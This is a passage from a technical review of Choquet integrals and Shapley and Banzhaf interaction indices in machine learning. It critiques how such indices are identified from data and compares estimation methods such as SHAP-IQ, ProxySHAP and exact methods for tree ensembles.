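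Later work usually fixes k at 2 in advance, and Timonin reports that 2-additive capacities are the most common choice. They have few enough parameters for small data sets and give each pair of criteria just one interaction. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) reports that 2-additive capacities have proved flexible enough in decision analysis. They are also much easier to keep monotone, as the next form shows.

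### One pair, written with min and max

Bresson, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Representation and Learning of Hierarchical 2-additive Choquet Integrals*, write the 2-additive Choquet integral as a small neural network, whose weights a program adjusts in many small steps to reduce the error. For two inputs u₁ and u₂, the score is

C(u) = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + b · min(u₁, u₂) + c · max(u₁, u₂).

The four weights must be nonnegative and add up to 1. With more inputs, each pair has its own b and c, for a total of n² weights. These conditions are enough to keep the capacity monotone, and every 2-additive capacity can be written this way. Ten inputs need 100 of these simple conditions, compared with 5,110 constraints for an unrestricted capacity.

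Setting one input to 1 and the other to 0 gives the single weights, μ(1) = a₁ + c and μ(2) = a₂ + c. Both inputs together weigh a₁ + a₂ + b + c. The interaction index is therefore

I = (a₁ + a₂ + b + c) − (a₁ + c) − (a₂ + c) = b − c.

No data can determine b and c separately, so b cannot be read as the amount of complementarity or c as the amount of substitution. The lower and the higher of two numbers add up to the same total as the numbers themselves. Adding any amount to both b and c and subtracting it from a₁ and a₂ therefore leaves the score unchanged for every input, as in these three models.

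| a₁ and a₂ | b | c | Score for inputs 0.8 and 0.5 | Interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 each | 0.2 | 0 | 0.62 | +0.2 |
| 0.3 each | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.62 | +0.2 |
| 0.2 each | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.62 | +0.2 |

All three have the same difference b − c and the same Shapley values, 0.5 for each input. An analyst should report these and ignore the separate weights.

The minimum of two inputs is half their sum minus half the gap between them, and the maximum is half their sum plus half the gap. Substituting this gives

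C(u) = φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ − ½ · I · |u₁ − u₂|,

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the Shapley values. The interaction affects the score only through the gap between the two inputs, so only examples in which they differ provide any information about it.

The 2020 paper also reports that the 21 Möbius values learned from data about computer processors varied little over 100 training runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.011. The paper presents this as stability across independent runs on a given data set, so the result mainly shows that the training procedure reaches nearly the same values each time. To find out whether data on other processors would give the same values, one has to resample the examples with replacement into a new data set of the same size, refit the model, repeat both steps several hundred times, and count how often each index is positive.

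### Inputs that rise and fall together

If two inputs are always equal, the data contain no information about their interaction. If they never differ by more than 0.1, changing the interaction index from −1 to +1 while keeping the Shapley values at 0.5 changes each score by at most 0.1. When the differences between the inputs are a tenth as large, estimating the index to the same precision takes roughly a hundred times as many examples.

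Image models provide an extreme case. A concept-based model scores how well an image matches each named concept in a list, such as "hair" or "muzzle", and classifies the image from these scores alone. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) takes the scores from CLIP, a model that compares images with text. In pictures of cats, dogs and cars, the scores for hair, muzzle and tail are strongly correlated, and the tail score is high even for images that show only a cat's face.

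CHOQOLATE passes all the concept scores through eight 2-additive Choquet integrals, which the paper calls nodes. A second layer of Choquet integrals turns the eight results into a score for each class. Training uses only the correct class labels and does not specify which concepts belong together. The table compares CHOQOLATE's average accuracy over 20 runs with that of the best of four other methods also limited to eight intermediate values.

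| Task | Concepts | Classes | CHOQOLATE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, dogs and cars | 39 | 3 | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| Architectural styles | 15 | 4 | 68.9% | 58.1% |
| Types of place | 80 | 6 | 64.2% | 56.9% |
| Bird species | 226 | 200 | 34.2% | 35.8% |

Its nodes are also easier to read than those of the other methods. One node groups ear, muzzle and torso, and another groups bodywork, licence plate and engine. Someone who knows the nodes are Choquet integrals might conclude that ears and muzzles interact.

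The paper's own experiments count against this. On the types of place, adding the min and max terms to a model with only single weights left essentially unchanged both accuracy and how strongly each node concentrates on a few concepts (0.694 against 0.691 on a scale from 0 to 1). Requiring all weights to be positive and add up to 1 mattered much more. Dropping this rule from the model with pair terms reduced accuracy from 64.9% to 56.9% and concentration to 0.425. The groups of concepts therefore reflect correlation between scores and the way training distributes weight, which is a different kind of dependence from interaction.

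Kazmierczak and colleagues also explain that the groups form because each training step changes a weight in proportion to its current size, so a weight that has fallen close to zero hardly moves again. In one node, "train" had the largest weight early in training, then the weights of related concepts grew and those of unrelated concepts dropped to zero. If several concepts carry nearly the same information, which one ends up with the weight may depend on which had the larger weight early in training. An analyst can test this by retraining from different starting weights. If the indices of individual concepts change but the importance of the group as a whole does not, it is better to merge the concepts into one input and interpret that.

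Correlations in the training data can also make a model's weights misleading about the world, even when they describe the model accurately. Waterbirds, a standard test set, consists of bird photographs pasted onto landscapes so that the type of bird matches the background in 95% of the training images. A model trained on these images relies partly on the background. Its Shapley values correctly show this, but the background does not determine the type of bird. After Kazmierczak and colleagues set the weights of the known background concepts to zero, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 46.5% to 68.3%.

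### Orderings that never occur

If some rankings of the inputs never occur in the data, some group weights never enter a Choquet score. Suppose every student at the school in Grabisch's example has their lowest mark in literature. The score then uses only the weights of all three subjects together, of the two sciences together, and of each science alone. The weights of literature alone and of literature with either science could take any values that keep the capacity monotone.

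The Shapley interaction index of mathematics and literature is +0.10 in the school's capacity, but capacities with an index anywhere between −0.25 and +0.525 could give these students exactly the same scores. Restricting the model to 2-additive capacities narrows the range to between −0.05 and +0.5. A fitting program would still report a single number, chosen in a way that has nothing to do with mathematics or literature.

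Fallah Tehrani and colleagues describe the general problem. For any one example with n inputs, the 2ⁿ − 1 minimum terms of the Choquet integral take at most n different values. If two terms are equal in every training example, only the sum of their Möbius values affects the fit, though monotonicity can still limit how that sum is split between them. In the school example, all four terms that include literature equal the literature mark.

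Before considering the outcomes, the 2012 paper uses this to find how large k needs to be. It treats two terms as equivalent if they differ by less than 0.1 in at least 90% of the examples. The typical result was 4 for the house price data, which have eight inputs, and 3 for the breast cancer data, which have seven. Interactions among more inputs than that were almost undetectable in those data. For the car data, which include every combination of input values, the result was 6, the maximum.

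When fitting a capacity, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Data-driven compression and efficient learning of the choquet integral*, first identify which weights the data support and optimise only those. Murray, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable AI for the Choquet Integral*, similarly correct their earlier indices, which assumed perfect knowledge of the capacity, to account for what the program actually learned. A simpler check adapts the test for necessary interaction to data. The analyst finds the lowest and highest values of the index among all capacities that fit almost as well as the best one. If the range includes both signs, the data do not determine whether the interaction is positive or negative.

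### A diagnosis learned from 29 cases

*Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (Alsaidi, Mahlaoui and colleagues, 2026) applies a learned 2-additive model to activated PI3K delta syndrome (APDS), a genetic immune disorder that affects an estimated one or two people per million. The data come from the immunology department of the Necker hospital in Paris and cover 29 patients with APDS and 193 similar patients without it. Software searched the patients' clinical notes and recorded each of 2,563 symptoms and other findings as present or absent.

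The method, called Shapley regression, uses the gap formula above in logistic regression, so its coefficients are the Shapley values and interaction indices. It does not require monotonicity, since a finding can count against a diagnosis. The learned function is therefore a game, and its indices can lie outside −1 to +1. The table shows average results on held-out patients. Sensitivity is the share of APDS patients the model detects, specificity is the share of other patients it rules out, and balanced accuracy is the average of the two.

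| Model | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley regression | 0.941 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| Neural network | 0.916 | 0.893 | 0.938 |
| Logistic regression | 0.907 | 0.860 | 0.953 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.884 | 0.793 | 0.974 |
| Random forest (decision trees) | 0.804 | 0.613 | 0.995 |

Logistic regression is the additive model here, so it is the relevant comparison for judging the value of interactions. With 29 cases, the difference in sensitivity is about two patients, and sensitivity varied by more than that across the five parts of the data used for testing. Logistic regression was also slightly better at ranking patients by risk. It gave a randomly chosen patient with APDS a higher risk than one without about 98.5% of the time, compared with 98.2% for Shapley regression. These results do not establish whether the interactions improve the diagnosis.

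A clinical expert recognised 18 of the 20 findings that counted most strongly towards APDS. One of the other two was tetanus, which appeared because the notes recorded tetanus vaccinations, so it reflected a real pattern in the hospital's records rather than a symptom of the disease.

The expert also reviewed the interactions among 30 prominent findings. Five core signs of APDS, including an enlarged spleen and a low lymphocyte count, had mostly negative interactions with other findings. Alsaidi and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, because a further finding adds little when a patient already has a core sign. Pleural effusion and allergy counted against APDS on their own but had strong positive interactions, such as the one between pleural effusion and pain.

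These readings are medically plausible, but the fitting method could produce the same pattern without any interaction. The model has 2,563 Shapley values and 3,283,203 pair indices, or about 14,800 coefficients per patient, so many different models fit the data equally well. Alsaidi and colleagues choose among them with a ridge penalty, which favours a small sum of squared coefficients.

Suppose finding 1 raises the model's score by 1 and finding 2 never occurs. A patient with finding 1 alone has a gap of 1 between the two inputs and scores φ₁ − ½I, so any values with φ₁ − ½I = 1 fit perfectly. One solution is φ₁ = 1 and I = 0, whose squares sum to 1. Another is φ₁ = 0.8 and I = −0.4, whose squares sum to 0.8, the lowest possible total. The ridge penalty therefore favors the second solution, in which the negative I makes finding 1 redundant with a finding that no patient had.

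With 100 such absent partners, 96% of the effect of finding 1 would move into negative interactions. If finding 1 lowered the score instead, they would be positive. Strong signs of the disease would therefore have negative interactions with rare findings, and signs against it would have positive ones, which matches the study's results. Real findings do sometimes occur together, and some of the interactions may be genuine, but the pattern alone is weak evidence of redundancy.

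The study excluded interactions whose coefficient was zero in more than 30% of the fits. This rule removes very little, because a ridge penalty shrinks coefficients but almost never makes one exactly zero. The rule also does not require a coefficient's sign to stay the same across fits. The penalty makes the indices more stable by limiting how much they can vary, and the paper argues that this makes them trustworthy. But a very heavy penalty would make every index almost zero in every sample, and those indices would be stable but would give no information about patients.

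Two checks are better. The first refits the model with the penalty on the Möbius values, as in choquistic regression. A pair that never occurs together then gets a value of zero, because its minimum is zero for every patient. The second simulates diagnoses for the same patients from the fitted logistic regression, which has no interactions, and runs Shapley regression on them. Any interactions that appear must come from the method.

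Other penalties have side effects too. CHOQOLATE penalises the sum of b and c for each pair. For a given interaction index I, this sum is lowest when b or c is zero, where it equals |I|. The penalty therefore shrinks interactions directly and can remove weak but real ones.

### When the scales are learned too

Bresson and colleagues' 2020 model can also learn to rescale each input with a smooth rising curve. The next table gives its mean squared error when predicting a numerical rating.

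| Data set | Weighted sum | Choquet integral | Choquet integral with learned scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer processors | 0.0022 | 0.0023 | 0.0009 |
| Fuel consumption | 0.0089 | 0.0084 | 0.0056 |
| Boston house prices | 0.0174 | 0.0157 | 0.0072 |
| Acceptability of cars | 0.0434 | 0.0437 | 0.0264 |

Interactions alone help little or not at all here, and nearly all of the improvement comes with the learned scales. The paper does not test a weighted sum with learned scales, so we can't tell how much of the improvement would remain without interactions. That comparison matters because a curved scale can produce some of the same effect as an interaction, as logarithms do in the Human Development Index.

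A curved scale cannot fully replace an interaction. In *On the Identifiability of Hierarchical Decision Models*, Bresson, Cohen and colleagues (2021) prove that if two hierarchical models with the same grouping of criteria give the same score to every possible option, they have the same scales and the same capacities. The result requires that each scale be continuous and run from 0 to 1, and that each criterion affect the score somewhere. The intuition with two inputs is that the interaction term has a kink where the inputs are equal, and rescaling each input separately cannot produce a kink that depends on which input is higher.

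However, the theorem assumes that the score of every possible option is known without error, while a data set contains a limited number of options, often with noisy scores and few options near the kink. The paper leaves open whether models with nearly equal scores must have nearly equal capacities. An analyst can first fit an additive model with equally flexible scales, and interpret the interactions only if adding them clearly reduces the error on held-out examples.

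### Larger interactions in a model that allows only pairs

A 2-additive model has to represent any interaction among three or more inputs through its single and pair terms, so the value it gives a pair depends on how common the other inputs are. Suppose four findings affect a risk score exactly as in the four-criteria example, and each patient has each finding independently with the same probability. A least-squares fit over many patients then gives every pair its weighted Banzhaf interaction index, which is +0.38 if that probability is 0.1 but −0.05 if it is 0.5.

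Two hospitals could therefore learn coefficients with opposite signs for the same pair of findings, even though the findings work the same way in both. Neither coefficient is the Shapley interaction index of the underlying function, which is +0.133, even if the software labels it as that index.

Comparing values of k on held-out data helps but does not always reveal how many inputs actually interact at once. Alsaidi and colleagues made this comparison on eight other data sets. With a ridge penalty, accuracy was highest at k = 1 for three of them, at k = 2 for three, and at k = 4 and k = 7 for the other two. They also generated artificial data in which only products of two inputs affected the outcome. The most accurate model for these data had k = 2 without a penalty but k = 4 with the ridge penalty.

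For an important pair, splitting the data by a third input and estimating the interaction in each part is more informative. In the four-criteria example, two findings have an interaction of +0.6 among patients with neither of the other two findings and −0.6 among patients with exactly one of them. A 2-additive model fitted to all patients cannot show either value, however many patients there are.

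## Computing the indices for many criteria

Each pair among n criteria has 2ⁿ⁻² contexts, so every extra criterion doubles the work of calculating the pair's index exactly.

| Criteria | Contexts per pair | Pairs | Weights in the whole capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 262,144 | 190 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 268,435,456 | 435 | 1,073,741,824 |

An ordinary computer can easily handle 20 criteria if the weights are already stored. But if each weight takes a hundredth of a second to obtain, which is realistic when a trained model has to produce it, 20 criteria take about three hours and 30 take about four months.

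If the capacity is k-additive and the analyst knows its Möbius transform, the Möbius formulas for the Shapley and Banzhaf indices of a pair involve only the groups T that contain the pair and have at most k members. With 30 criteria, there is one such group for k = 2, 29 for k = 3 and 407 for k = 4. If the analyst knows only the weights, the 4,525 weights of groups with at most three criteria are enough for k = 3, because m(T) depends only on the weights of T and its subgroups. The capacity must actually be k-additive, however. The four-criteria example is not 2-additive, and assuming k = 2 there would give +0.6 for every pair.

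### Drawing contexts at random

Without such a shortcut, an analyst can estimate the index from a sample of contexts. Gutiérrez, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Calculating the interaction index of a fuzzy measure*, draw these contexts from the random orders that give the Shapley index its weights.

1. Treat the pair as one block and put it in random order with the other n − 2 criteria.
2. Take everything before the block as the context T.
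3. Look up the four weights and calculate Δij μ(T).
4. Repeat many times and average the results.

In the four-criteria example, each draw gives +0.6, −0.6 or +0.4 with equal probability. The standard deviation is 0.52, so the standard error after m draws is 0.52/√m. About 60 draws reduce the 95% margin of error to 0.133, the size of the index. If the individual draws are kept, the average of their absolute values estimates the absolute index without further sampling.

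The sampling error depends on the number of draws and on how much the marginal interactions vary, but not directly on the number of contexts. For any capacity, the marginal interactions lie between −1 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 1. About 38,000 draws are therefore enough to estimate a pair's index to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether there are 30 criteria or 300.

One random order of all the criteria also gives one draw for every pair of neighbouring criteria. With 100 criteria, each order covers 99 of the 4,950 pairs and requires about 200 weights. Averaging 1,000 draws per pair takes 50,000 orders and about 10 million weights. Gutiérrez and colleagues tested this on four capacities with 100 criteria for which the exact indices are known. The stratified method in the last column controls how many draws come from each size of context.

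| How the capacity weighs a group | Exact index of a pair | Average error, 1,000 draws per pair | Average error, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 up to 40 members, then 0.05 for each further member up to 60 | 0 | 0.00018 | 0 |
| By size, with later members adding more | 0.00045 | 0.00009 | 0 |
| By its heaviest member | −0.001 to −0.031 | 0.0011 | 0.0003 |
| By the number of complete pairs of shoes in it | −0.0022 or +0.0025 | 0.00016 | 0.00014 |

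The indices are tiny, so even these tiny errors can be large relative to them. For the second capacity, the average error is about a fifth of the index, and the worst error among the 4,950 pairs is nearly as large as the index.

The paper also calculates an error bound that should hold with 99.9% confidence, 3.29 × (largest − smallest marginal interaction)/(2√m). For the first capacity, the bound is 0.0052, which is 29 times the average error. It is loose because it allows for half the draws falling at each extreme, while in this capacity two criteria interact in only two of the 99 context sizes. The paper's tables show bounds and errors on different scales, which makes the bound look much tighter than it is.

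The stratified method uses half the draws to measure how much the marginal interactions vary at each context size, then takes most of the rest from the sizes where they vary most. The first two capacities are easy tests because they depend only on the size of a group, so one context of each size is enough to compute the index exactly. The method makes no error on them. The third capacity is a better test, and there the method cuts the average error by about 70%.

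### Tossing a coin for each criterion

To estimate the Banzhaf index, the analyst tosses a fair coin for each of the other criteria and uses those that come up heads as the context. In the four-criteria example, a draw gives −0.6 half the time, +0.6 a quarter of the time and +0.4 a quarter of the time. The standard deviation is 0.55, almost the same as for the Shapley index. However, it takes about 470 draws to bring the margin of error down to the size of the index, because the Banzhaf index (−0.05) is closer to zero than the Shapley index (+0.133).

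Coin tosses have an advantage when the analyst wants the index of every pair. Suppose one tosses a coin for all n criteria and looks up the weight of the resulting group T. For any pair, the Banzhaf index is the average of

4μ(T) if T contains both criteria or neither, and −4μ(T) if it contains exactly one.

With 100 criteria, the weight of a single group improves the estimates for all 4,950 pairs, because for any pair, a quarter of all groups contain both criteria, a quarter contain neither, a quarter contain only the first, and a quarter contain only the second.

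For any one pair, though, this estimate is noisier. In the four-criteria example, the variance per weight is 4.6, and most of it comes from the general level of the weights, which has nothing to do with interaction. Subtracting the average weight, 0.4375, from every weight reduces the variance to 1.5 without changing the index. Subtracting the best linear fit, in which each criterion adds 0.275, reduces it to 0.33 and also leaves the index unchanged, because a linear function has no interactions. Some of the newest methods use the same trick with a better approximation than a linear one.

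### When a trained model supplies the weights

If the set function is a trained model, evaluating each new group requires running the model, so the aim is to get accurate indices from few runs. The model's outputs can also have any range, and the error bounds grow in proportion to that range.

*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) extends the sharing of queries from the Banzhaf index to the Shapley index and every other index satisfying linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. In such an index, the coefficient of a group's weight depends only on the group's size and on how many of the pair's two criteria it contains, so one query updates the estimate for every pair. SHAP-IQ queries all of the smallest and largest groups where the query budget allows, because there are few of them and each has a large coefficient, and samples the rest. The probability of an error larger than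 ε is at most σ²/(Kε²), where K is the number of sampled queries and σ² is the variance of one query's contribution.

SHAP-IQ estimated Shapley interactions more accurately than sampling random orders did with the same number of queries, both on film reviews of 14 words and on images divided into 14 segments. For Faith-Shap, a least-squares method did better on the reviews, but SHAP-IQ did better on artificial functions of 30 features. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every case.

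Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) proved in *KernelSHAP-IQ* that the Shapley indices of pairs also solve a weighted least-squares problem. For larger groups, this is a conjecture supported by numerical checks. KernelSHAP-IQ uses this result to fit the indices to the queried groups. In one example, a model predicts the price of a house in San Francisco, and the Shapley values of longitude and latitude are both positive. When the explanation also includes a term for each pair, latitude's own positive contribution disappears and is attributed to its combination with longitude.

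KernelSHAP-IQ is accurate with enough queries, but it has to fit a term for each feature and each pair of features, which means 465 terms for 30 features and 5,050 for 100.

### Replacing the model with trees

ProxySHAP, the 2026 method of Thies and colleagues, queries the model on a sample of groups and fits an ensemble of decision trees that predicts the output from which features are present. It then calculates the indices of the trees exactly, which is easy because a group reaches a leaf only if it contains certain features and lacks certain others. Suppose a leaf has the value 1, and a group reaches it only if it contains features 1, 2 and 3 but not 4. This leaf gives features 1 and 2 a marginal interaction of 1 if feature 3 is present and 4 is absent, and 0 otherwise. It therefore adds 1/4 to their Banzhaf index and 1/6 to their Shapley index. Summing these terms over all the leaves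 gives the trees' index without going through all 2ⁿ groups.

The trees only approximate the model, so even their exact indices can be wrong for the model. To correct for this, ProxySHAP can use SHAP-IQ's method to estimate the indices of the difference between the model and the trees, then add these to the trees' indices. The correction is noisy, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for problems with fewer than 30 features. In medium-sized problems, it improved the estimates only with more than 10,000 queries.

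Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than KernelSHAP-IQ and an earlier tree-based method, often by several orders of magnitude in squared error. It also worked with more than 1,000 features. Many of the tested models were tree ensembles, which favours a tree-based proxy, but its advantage remained for language, image and graph models.

In a test on CLIP with around 60 to 72 words and image patches per example, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result. But the uncorrected version gives an index of exactly zero to any two features that never occur on the same path through a tree, so a zero can mean either that the features do not interact or that there were too few queries for the trees to capture the interaction.

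For models that take graphs as input, such as molecules, *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) replaces the full table of 2ⁿ outputs with small tables, one for each atom, linked along the chemical bonds. With as few as 50 queries, the resulting Shapley values had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 to the exact ones, where 1 means proportional. SHAP-IQ and another sampling method needed 10 to 100 times as many queries. The same tables also give the pair indices without sampling noise, but they stay small only if distant atoms affect one another mainly through the atoms between them.

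### Exact indices for models made of trees

If the model consists of decision trees, no proxy is necessary. The method of Wettenstein and colleagues averages the curve D(x) at only eight fixed values of x. For pairs, the result is exact if no path through a tree uses more than 17 different features. For deeper trees, they find that the remaining error is smaller than the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic.

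One test compared the new method with TreeSHAP, the standard exact method, on 12 tree ensembles. On an ordinary processor, TreeSHAP did not finish computing the pair indices within ten minutes for two of the ensembles. On the other ten, the new method was between 3.8 and 58 times faster, with a median of 13. For one large ensemble, the time for 100 predictions fell from 2.8 seconds to 0.05. On graphics processors, the new method was slower in three of 11 comparisons. XGBoost, a widely used program for fitting tree ensembles, has adopted the version for ordinary processors.

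The calculation is exact, but its result depends on how the method fills in missing features. The method uses the share of training examples that followed each branch, so two trees that make identical predictions but test features in a different order can have different indices.

### Whether cost or noise favours one index

For a single pair of criteria, the two indices take about the same computation to estimate. Each draw uses four weights for either index, and the same error bound applies.

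Theoretical results favour the Banzhaf index for estimating all pairs at once. Thies and colleagues derive upper limits on the variance of one query's contribution when every query updates every pair. For outputs between −1 and 1, their formulas give the following limits.

| Features | Shapley, all group sizes equally likely | Banzhaf, all group sizes equally likely | Banzhaf, coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
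| 10 | 36 | 31 | 16 |
| 30 | 79 | 51 | 16 |
| 100 | 223 | 91 | 16 |

With 100 features, the Shapley index could therefore need about 14 times as many queries as the Banzhaf index with coin tosses for the same guarantee. The groups with the largest coefficients in a pair's Shapley index, such as the pair alone and everything except the pair, differ from pair to pair and rarely appear in a shared sample. Sampling designed for one pair would lower the Shapley limit to 16 too, but it would not suit the other pairs, while coin tosses suit all pairs equally well.

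These are worst-case limits, however. To show that no slower-growing limit would hold for Shapley interactions, the paper uses a model with the same output for every group, and subtracting that constant would remove the noise entirely. In the paper's experiments, as the number of features grew, the correction to ProxySHAP became even less useful for Banzhaf interactions than for Shapley interactions. Those experiments drew all group sizes equally often, so they don't test drawing groups by coin toss, but they show no practical advantage for the Banzhaf index.

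Rounding errors used to be another argument for the Banzhaf index. Wettenstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which Banzhaf values for trees were more robust to rounding than Shapley values. In their own test of single-feature values, TreeSHAP became unstable for trees more than 32 levels deep, while their method remained accurate. The Banzhaf index would still take less computation with their method, since it needs only x = ½ instead of eight values of x, but the difference rarely matters because exact pair indices already take only a fraction of a second to compute for many ensembles.

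Noise is therefore a reason to prefer the Banzhaf index mainly when an analyst wants the interaction index for every pair among a hundred or more features, can make few queries and has no good proxy.
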